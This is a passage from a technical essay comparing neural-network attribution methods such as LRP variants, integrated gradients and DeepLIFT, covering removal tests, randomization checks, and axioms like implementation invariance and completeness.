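For z+, the range is 1, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent probability takes 185 copies. For α = 2 and β = 1 in a network with ten layers, the bound on the range is 786,432, and the same guarantee would take more than 10¹⁴ copies. In a deep network, the guarantee is therefore practical only for z+.

The bound is weak even for z+ scores. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the average z+ score is about 0.00002, and an error of 0.1 would be far larger than that. The sample average may well settle much sooner than the bound implies, since the inequality uses only the range of the scores and not how much they vary. As Binder and colleagues note, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for both LRP and gradient methods, and only the constant differs.

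Part of this independence from the weights comes from measuring relevance as a share of the output. If we double all the weights in a ten-layer ReLU network without biases, the derivative and the output both become 1,024 times larger, so gradient × input stays the same as a share of the output. The rest comes from avoiding cancellation. LRP-0 scores can explode when contributions nearly cancel, even though the fractions add up to 1, so conservation alone doesn't keep scores small. Scores stay small under z+ because it uses only positive contributions, which can't cancel each other.

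Binder and colleagues' theorem covers LRP-γ only when γ is above 1 and large enough that the negative contributions to a unit are less than √γ times the positive ones, which excludes common settings such as γ = 0.25. The supplement to the conference version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* gives a practical reason to prefer large values. In removal tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, results were worse when β was too high or γ too low. In the supplement's example from SwinV2-T, an image transformer, γ = 10 is too low and γ = 1,000 is appropriate, though at 1,000 LRP-γ is practically the z+ rule.

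### Removal tests on images

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with integrated gradients and occlusion on ImageNet photographs. They removed pixels in order from most to least relevant, filled the gaps with a simple inpainting method, and recorded how fast the class score fell. All three methods did much better than removing pixels in random order. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and the researchers attributed this to VGG-16's more explicit structure.

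With integrated gradients, the class score fell by far the most steeply at the start and then levelled off. In one photograph of a Swiss mountain dog, most of the score was gone after 10 per cent of the pixels had been removed, though the dog looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients had found the pixels to which the network is most sensitive, and that removing them had in effect built an adversarial example, an image altered so that the network misclassifies it. LRP and occlusion removed the evidence for the class more steadily.

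Whether this result favours LRP depends on what we want to know. If a network's score really depends on a few scattered pixels, a method that finds them reveals something true about the network. LRP is more useful for learning which parts of the dog the network recognised.

They also measured speed and the heatmap's compressed file size, because they thought simpler heatmaps are easier to read.

| | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | LRP |
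|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, explanations per second | 2.4 | 5.8 | 204.1 |
| ResNet-50, explanations per second | 4.0 | 8.7 | 188.7 |
| VGG-16, file size in bytes | 698 | 5,795 | 1,828 |
| ResNet-50, file size in bytes | 694 | 5,978 | 2,928 |

Integrated gradients was slower here mostly because it used 25 evaluations per image. Gradient × input needs only one backward pass, so LRP has no such speed advantage over the plain derivative. File size measures only how simple a heatmap is, so a blank one would score best.

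### Tests on language models

The case against the plain derivative is stronger in transformers. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the other methods they tried on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and image transformers. They attribute the noisy results of gradient × input to shattered gradients, and found that SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did not solve the problem in large transformers. Integrated gradients also did far worse than both versions of LRP in the previous section's removal tests on BERT.

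The subject–verb benchmark by Arras and colleagues avoids the problem of unnatural inputs because it doesn't remove anything from the input. It has about 29,000 natural sentences in which a parser identified the subject of the verb. Each method explains the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms, and the researchers used only sentences that the model got right. The table shows the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, repeating the earlier results for LRP and adding those for the other methods.

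| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Size of the derivative | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

(ALTI-Logit breaks the output down into contributions from the attention layers and, like CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants.)

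Gradient × input is slightly worse than random scores on GPT-2 and not much better than random on Llama. AttnLRP is also gradient × input, but with a changed backward pass at nonlinear operations such as products and normalization layers. On Llama, these changes raise the share from 0.37 to 0.88.

The advantage is less clear on BERT-base, where the size of the derivative, not multiplied by the input, does as well as AttnLRP. On BERT-large, AttnLRP leads by 0.64 to 0.56. Even on Llama, AttnLRP puts only 39 per cent of its positive relevance on the subject, though this is more than the 18 per cent for gradient × input and 13 per cent for random scores.

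The benchmark leaves out integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Arras and colleagues explain that both need settings, such as a baseline or an amount of noise, that users cannot tune when they don't know the right answer. So the benchmark shows that LRP beats the raw derivative taken at a single point, but not whether it beats averaged derivatives.

### How z+ forgets the output

At each layer, the z+ rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. *When Explanations Lie* shows that the product of many such matrices tends towards a matrix of rank one, in which all columns are multiples of a single column. Such a matrix produces the same heatmap, up to a scale factor, whatever relevance we start with at the top. The theorem assumes that the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal, meaning that any two units share at least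 one input with a positive contribution.

A small constructed network shows the effect. Every layer has three units, arranged in a circle, and each unit computes

ReLU(2 · own input + next input − 2 · remaining input)

If all three inputs are 1, every unit in every layer outputs 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. Under z+, a unit passes ⅔ of its relevance to its own input and ⅓ to the next. As a matrix with one column per unit, and multiplied by itself once, this is

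| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | | Unit 1, two layers | Unit 2, two layers | Unit 3, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Input 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |

The columns are already more alike after two layers. LRP-0 passes down 2, 1 and −2 instead, and its columns move apart:

| Layers | z+, first output | z+, second output | LRP-0, first output | LRP-0, second output |
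|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 2, 1, −2 | −2, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.44, 0.22 | 0.22, 0.33, 0.44 | −23, 30, −6 | −6, −23, 30 |
| 10 | 0.335, 0.331, 0.335 | 0.335, 0.335, 0.331 | −47,320, 234,073, −186,752 | −186,752, −47,320, 234,073 |

After ten layers, z+ gives practically the same explanation for both outputs, though they respond to the inputs in completely different ways. LRP-0 still gives different explanations, but its enormous scores cancel to a total of 1 and can't be read as shares of the output. In this network, each layer multiplies the difference between the two explanations by 0.58 under z+ and by 3.6 under LRP-0. Under LRP-γ, the factor lies in between. It is 2.3 at γ = 0.25 and exactly 1 at γ = 2, and above that the explanations start to merge. So γ controls both how much the noise is damped and how much of the upper layers' influence remains.

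*When Explanations Lie* tested real networks on 200 images each: a small network for CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The researchers started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and measured how closely the results aligned, where 1 means they pointed in the same direction. All the methods that modify backpropagation reached at least 0.99, except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. The αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its heatmaps were rather noisy. With z+, the median was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network.

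They also explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. For the converging methods, the two heatmaps were almost identical. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the z+ heatmaps of VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were hard to tell apart.

DeepLIFT also handles positive and negative contributions separately, but negative weights turn negative relevance into positive relevance as it passes down through the layers, so the two keep mixing. When the researchers removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule depends on how a network is built, so collapse is a separate problem from the one the critics raised in 2017.

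The usual mixture of rules only partly helps. With LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers, the heatmaps of VGG-16 changed with the upper layers, but only by whole regions becoming stronger or weaker. The detail within each region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer, the mixture did not prevent the collapse.

### The dispute over randomization tests

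*When Explanations Lie* also used a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and compares the heatmaps before and after. If the heatmaps hardly change, the method can't be explaining what the network learned. The converging methods failed this test, and their heatmaps stayed similar even after convolutional layers were randomized.

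In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's developers, object to using the test to rank methods. They found that LRP and guided backpropagation, another modified backward pass, did badly on randomization. But both methods clearly beat the derivative, gradient × input and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred parts of the image and compared the effect with each method's scores.

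Their first explanation concerns the similarity measure, SSIM, which compares two heatmaps patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, identical patches give 2/2 = 1 and unrelated ones give 0. A method that produced fresh random noise for every network would therefore pass perfectly. A noisy method gets part of its good result in the same way, and the test can't separate this from real sensitivity to the weights.

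The second explanation is that randomizing the top layers leaves the network's lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a feature, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful method must give that feature a low score both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and found that uniform areas, such as the surface of a lake, stayed irrelevant while outlines and faces stayed relevant. When they randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, skip connections carried activations past it. The class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a similar heatmap was the correct result.

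Given these arguments, a low rank on the randomization test isn't enough to reject a method. The arguments don't affect the matrix theorem or the comparison of two random relevance vectors, which uses neither SSIM nor random weights. The comparison between two classes does use SSIM, but it leaves the trained network unchanged. Unresponsive lower layers can explain why the two heatmaps have the same blank areas, but not why the remaining areas match almost perfectly.

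Good results on blurring tests aren't conclusive either. *When Explanations Lie* points out that most ImageNet photographs show objects of only one class. On these photographs, a heatmap that marks the object whatever class we ask about will still highlight the pixels whose removal lowers the score. A picture with objects of two classes is a harder test for z+, because the explanation has to change with the class we ask about.

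## Should an attribution depend only on the function?

An attribution should depend only on the function if we want to know which inputs an output depends on. But when the question is how a particular network arrived at its output, a difference between the attributions for two networks that compute the same function may be informative rather than an error. Papers that adopt implementation invariance as an axiom rarely separate these two questions.

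### Arguments for the axiom

If two networks give the same output for every input, their outputs also respond in the same way to any change in the input. Attribution scores that differ between the two networks therefore can't be measuring that response. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, for example, two cancelling neurons were enough to make the z+ rule highlight photographs that could not affect the output.

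*Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends integrated gradients to pairs of features, defends the axiom by arguing that without it, scores may describe unimportant aspects of a model's structure instead of its decision surface. The paper criticises an earlier method that detects feature interactions by looking at a network's first layer, because two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers.

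Sundararajan and colleagues took their framework, including this axiom, from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how to divide the cost of a joint project among the participants. Economists write the cost as a function of the participants' demands, so there are no hidden units for a method to depend on, and nobody needs to argue for the axiom. A neural network does have hidden units, so the analogy doesn't show whether an explanation should ignore them.

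### Arguments against it

Papers that reject the axiom outright are hard to find. Opposition mostly takes the form of reservations, some of them from people who use the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues concede at the end of their 2017 paper that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network". In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) define an attribution as something computed from the input, the baseline and the function, but note that the definition could be widened to include the implementation.

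The maximum of two numbers, from the previous section, shows why someone might want an attribution to depend on how a network computes its function. One network computed the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1.01, 1), these two terms are 1 and 0.01, and z+ gave 1 to x₂ and 0.01 to x₁. The other network treated its inputs alike, and z+ gave them almost equal scores. Because both networks compute the same function, the two sets of scores can't both describe it, but each can describe how its network calculates the maximum.

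This defence works for only one of the critics' two networks. In g, the output unit computes 2 − 1, and DeepLIFT's scores are 2 and −1. In f, the output unit computes 3 − 1 − 1, where the last term is the bias, but DeepLIFT's scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which appear nowhere in the calculation. A score can therefore depend on a network's structure without describing it.

LRP-ε is even harder to defend on the grounds that scores should reflect the network's mechanism. Rescaling a hidden unit changes only the size of one intermediate number in the mechanism, but it can reverse the ranking of two features. Anyone who wants scores to reflect the mechanism has to specify which differences between networks matter, and a difference in the scale of a hidden unit shouldn't.

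One number per input also can't convey much about a mechanism. The scores 0.01 and 1 would equally fit a network that adds about a hundredth of x₁ to x₂.

### Why the axiom leads back to the derivative

Suppose we accept the axiom, so an attribution may use only the function, the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues add two more requirements. Dummy, which they call sensitivity(b), requires a score of 0 for any feature the function doesn't depend on. Linearity requires the scores for aF + bG to be a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G.

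Lundstrom and colleagues show that, under these requirements, a feature's score for a differentiable function can depend on the function only through its derivative with respect to that feature. If F and G have the same derivative with respect to xᵢ everywhere, then F − G doesn't depend on xᵢ, so dummy gives xᵢ a score of 0 for F − G. By linearity, that score is xᵢ's score for F minus its score for G, so the two are equal.

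By "the derivative" we mean the derivative over the whole region, not only at the input. Leave-one-out and Shapley values satisfy invariance, dummy and linearity, and we could compute both by integrating derivatives along lines. But a method that uses anything beyond the function's derivatives must violate at least one of these three requirements.

The z+ rule violates all three, as the network y = (x₁ + x₂) − x₂ shows. At (1, 3), z+ gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1 and 3 for the first hidden unit, x₁ + x₂, and 0 and 3 for the second, x₂. Linearity requires scores of 1 and 0 for their difference, but z+ gives 0.25 and 0.75, so most of the credit goes to x₂, which doesn't affect the output.

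### The path-method theorem

Completeness narrows the choice further. A path method walks from the baseline to the input along some path γ and adds up each feature's derivative times its small steps:

scoreᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ · dγᵢ/dα dα

Integrated gradients is the path method that uses the straight line. For the product g₁g₂ between (0, 0) and (2, 3), we earlier found the splits 0 and 6, 6 and 0, and 3 and 3. The first two come from paths along the edges of the rectangle with these points as opposite corners, and the third comes from the diagonal.

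Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved a representation theorem for cost sharing. It assumes that the cost is zero when nobody demands anything, that the cost never falls when a demand grows, and that nobody's share is negative. Any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy is then a path method or an average of path methods, using only paths along which no demand decreases. Shapley values are such an average, over the n! paths that change one feature at a time.

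Sundararajan and colleagues applied the theorem to neural networks. They state that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. If so, any version of LRP that isn't a path method must violate at least one of the four, but the theorem doesn't determine which. In a ReLU network with biases, LRP-0 violates either completeness or implementation invariance, depending on how it treats the biases.

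The dummy property also conflicts with conservation as LRP uses it, where the scores add up to the output itself instead of its change from a baseline. If a function always equals 5, the dummy property gives every input a score of 0, so the scores can't add up to 5 unless the biases also receive relevance.

Satisfying all four requirements usually takes extra computing time, because a path method needs derivatives at many points. It can also make attributions less stable. Lundstrom and colleagues show that integrated gradients can change abruptly with the input in networks with ReLU or max functions, but not in networks whose derivative changes gradually.

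### The gap in the theorem

Lundstrom and colleagues found that the claim about neural networks is false if "path methods" means what it does in Friedman's theorem. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so attributions have to allow negative scores, and allowing them also admits paths along which an input both rises and falls.

They prove that such a counterexample exists, and the function x₁x₂ provides a simple one. To get from (0, 0) to (1, 1), first go once around the square:

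(0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 1) → (0, 0)

The path then goes to (1, 0) and on to (1, 1). The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, so the score for x₁ drops by 1 along the top edge, where x₁ falls from 1 to 0, and doesn't change along the bottom edge, where x₂ is 0. The score for x₂ rises by 1 each time the path goes up the right edge, and doesn't change along the left edge, where x₁ is 0. The final scores are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to the correct total of 1, but a second lap would change them to −2 and 3.

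This method satisfies all four requirements, but it can't be an average of paths that only move forward, because those never give a negative score when the function rises with both inputs. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether the four requirements would at least force a method to be an average of path methods if paths may double back.

To repair the theorem, they add a condition called non-decreasing positivity. If no feature can lower the output by moving from its baseline value towards its actual value, no feature may get a negative score. The looped path violates this condition. With it, completeness, linearity and dummy once again leave only averages of forward-moving path methods. (Invariance isn't on the list because they build it into their definition of an attribution.)

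Friedman's theorem covers non-decreasing functions, but a network can decrease, so the proof first adds a linear function to the network. On a bounded region, a smooth network has bounded derivatives, so a steep enough linear function makes the sum non-decreasing. The theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity lets us subtract the linear function's attribution. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths don't run along the kinks. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink of max(x₁, x₂), so integrated gradients is undefined for this function between those points.

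For LRP, the correction means that a method can meet all four requirements of 2017 without being one of Friedman's path methods. The result about derivatives still holds because it needs only invariance, dummy and linearity.

### Which path?

Many path methods remain, and Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because of symmetry. Symmetry requires two features to get the same score if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same value and the same baseline. They claimed that only the straight line guarantees this, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* cites a counterexample by Lerma and Lucas. A method can follow the straight line whenever two features have the same value and the same baseline, and follow a curve otherwise. It still satisfies symmetry, which applies only in the first case.

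The paper then proves four characterizations that do single out integrated gradients:

| Starting point | What else it takes |
|---|---|
| Path methods that only move forward | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| Linearity, completeness and non-decreasing positivity | Affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| Linearity, completeness and dummy | Symmetric monotonicity |
| Any attribution method for smooth (analytic) functions | A fixed split for products of powers, and continuity |

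Affine scale invariance means that the scores don't change if we convert a feature and its baseline from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjust the model to match. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each feature's score must be proportional to its value, as when investors are paid according to what they put in. According to the paper, though, this seems more natural for investors than for the inputs of a network.

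Under symmetric monotonicity, if one function always rises at least as fast with one feature as another function does with a second feature, the first feature's score per unit of change must be at least as high as the second's. For ReLU networks, the paper requires either a stronger version of this condition or non-decreasing positivity in addition to it.

The function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, which equals 2¹⁰¹ at (2, 2), illustrates the last row. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the total because x₁ enters the product 100 times, whereas Shapley values give each feature half. Both splits depend only on the function, so implementation invariance is no basis for choosing between them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* concludes that a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

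### Invariance without information

A method that gives every input a score of 0 satisfies implementation invariance, as well as dummy, linearity, symmetry and non-decreasing positivity. Only completeness and sensitivity rule it out. Dividing the change in the output equally among all the features satisfies implementation invariance and completeness but fails dummy. Failing implementation invariance can therefore disqualify a method, but satisfying it is no evidence that the scores are good.

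### Shifting the input

Integrated gradients can also change when the network's behaviour seems to stay the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same images with values from −1 to 0. It had the same weights, and they adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift:

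b₂ = b₁ − w · m

where m is the constant that they added to the pixels. Both networks classified 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly, with the same output for each image.

The derivative was the same in both networks, but gradient × input and LRP gave different heatmaps for the two. Integrated gradients also gave different heatmaps when the baseline was all zeros. It gave the same heatmap for both networks when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value, which is black in either encoding.

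A two-pixel example shows why. Suppose the network computes y = 2x₁ − x₂, and the first pixel is white and the second black. In the original encoding, the input is (1, 0) and the output is 2. After a shift of −1, the input is (0, −1) and the network becomes y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, so the output is still 2.

| Method | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |
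| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 2 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| LRP-0, biases included | 2 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| LRP-0, biases left out | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 |

This doesn't contradict the implementation invariance of integrated gradients. The two networks are not functionally equivalent, because at the input (0, −1) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 2. The zero baseline also represents different images, black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) points out that implementation invariance compares two models under one shared explanation set-up.

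Affine scale invariance is the requirement that covers the experiment. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) explains it as the idea that the attribution should not depend on a variable's units or zero point. Integrated gradients satisfies it as long as we convert the baseline along with the input.

Kindermans and colleagues also added patterns to the images instead of a constant brightness. With a checkerboard, even the black baseline failed, because a uniform image is no longer the shifted version of the original baseline. They then used a drawing of a cat to design a shift that would make gradient × input show the cat as the explanation for a digit. They kept the shift small enough to leave the digit visible. The cat also appeared in the heatmaps of LRP and of integrated gradients with either baseline. Only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from the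 covariance of the data, was unaffected.

These results show that a fixed recipe for choosing the baseline can fail. With integrated gradients, a user who knows about the shift can correct for it by changing the baseline. LRP-0 measures every input from zero, so the user would have to change the rule or the encoding. LRP-0's attributions can therefore depend on how we encode the pixels, even where they don't depend on how we build the network.

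Kindermans and colleagues are wrong, though, to write that the plain derivative would differ between networks with different weights even if their predictions agreed for every input. By the chain rule, such networks would have the same derivative.

### What invariance means for hidden units

Someone who wants to know how a network works may want scores for its hidden units. The axiom then needs a new reading, because hidden units are part of the implementation, which attributions are not supposed to depend on. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a 2024 LessWrong post from an AI safety organisation, uses integrated gradients to measure how strongly the units in one layer influence those in a later one. Its version of the axiom requires the same attributions for any two networks whose activations in those two layers agree for every input, so only what happens between the layers counts as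 implementation.

We can apply integrated gradients to the hidden layer of the critics' networks f and g, along a straight line from the baseline activations to the actual ones. In f, the hidden activations go from (0, 0) to (3, 1), and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, they go from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and the scores are 2 and −1. These are exactly the DeepLIFT scores that the critics used as evidence of a violation. As scores for hidden units, they are not evidence of a violation, because the hidden layers of f and g hold different activations and the output is a different function of them.

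Total conductance instead follows the bent path of the hidden activations, and it gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that hidden activations may rise and fall along the way, so paths that double back are useful after all.

They also tested scores of this kind on a photograph of two traffic lights. They ranked the units in a convolutional layer of ResNet-152 by how much they contributed to the integrated gradients around one light, and switched off the top 1 per cent. The attributions moved to the other light, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. The result comes from a single picture, but it concerns how the network uses its units, which pixel scores alone could not have revealed.

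Apollo Research adds a requirement for hidden layers. If we rotate a layer's coordinates so that one axis points along the current activation vector, that coordinate should get all the credit, since the others are zero. Apollo Research argues that a layer's activations have no natural set of axes, so an attribution should behave sensibly whichever axes we use. This is less convincing right after a ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. Apollo Research also sketches a proof that only integrated gradients meets this requirement along with the other four. But the proof starts from Friedman's theorem in the form that Lundstrom and colleagues had refuted, so it needs their extra condition too.

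Choosing a baseline is also difficult. With sigmoid units, a baseline of zero in one layer doesn't produce zero in the next, because a sigmoid outputs ½ when its input is zero. Average activations have the same problem, because the network usually doesn't map one layer's average to the next layer's average. As a result, the scores in successive layers don't add up consistently. Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose a baseline.

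### Is completeness worth having?

A commenter on the Apollo Research post doubts completeness rather than invariance. The commenter sees no reason to want completeness, thinks no sensible method can provide it, and also doubts attribution in general. Someone replies that scores need some kind of normalization to count as attributions, but isn't confident either.

The product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) gives a reason to doubt completeness. Removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that input, and they add up to 2. Completeness requires reducing them to a total of 1, although neither input could have produced half the output alone. On the other hand, when either of two inputs is enough to saturate a unit, leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, while completeness at least guarantees that some input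 gets credit.
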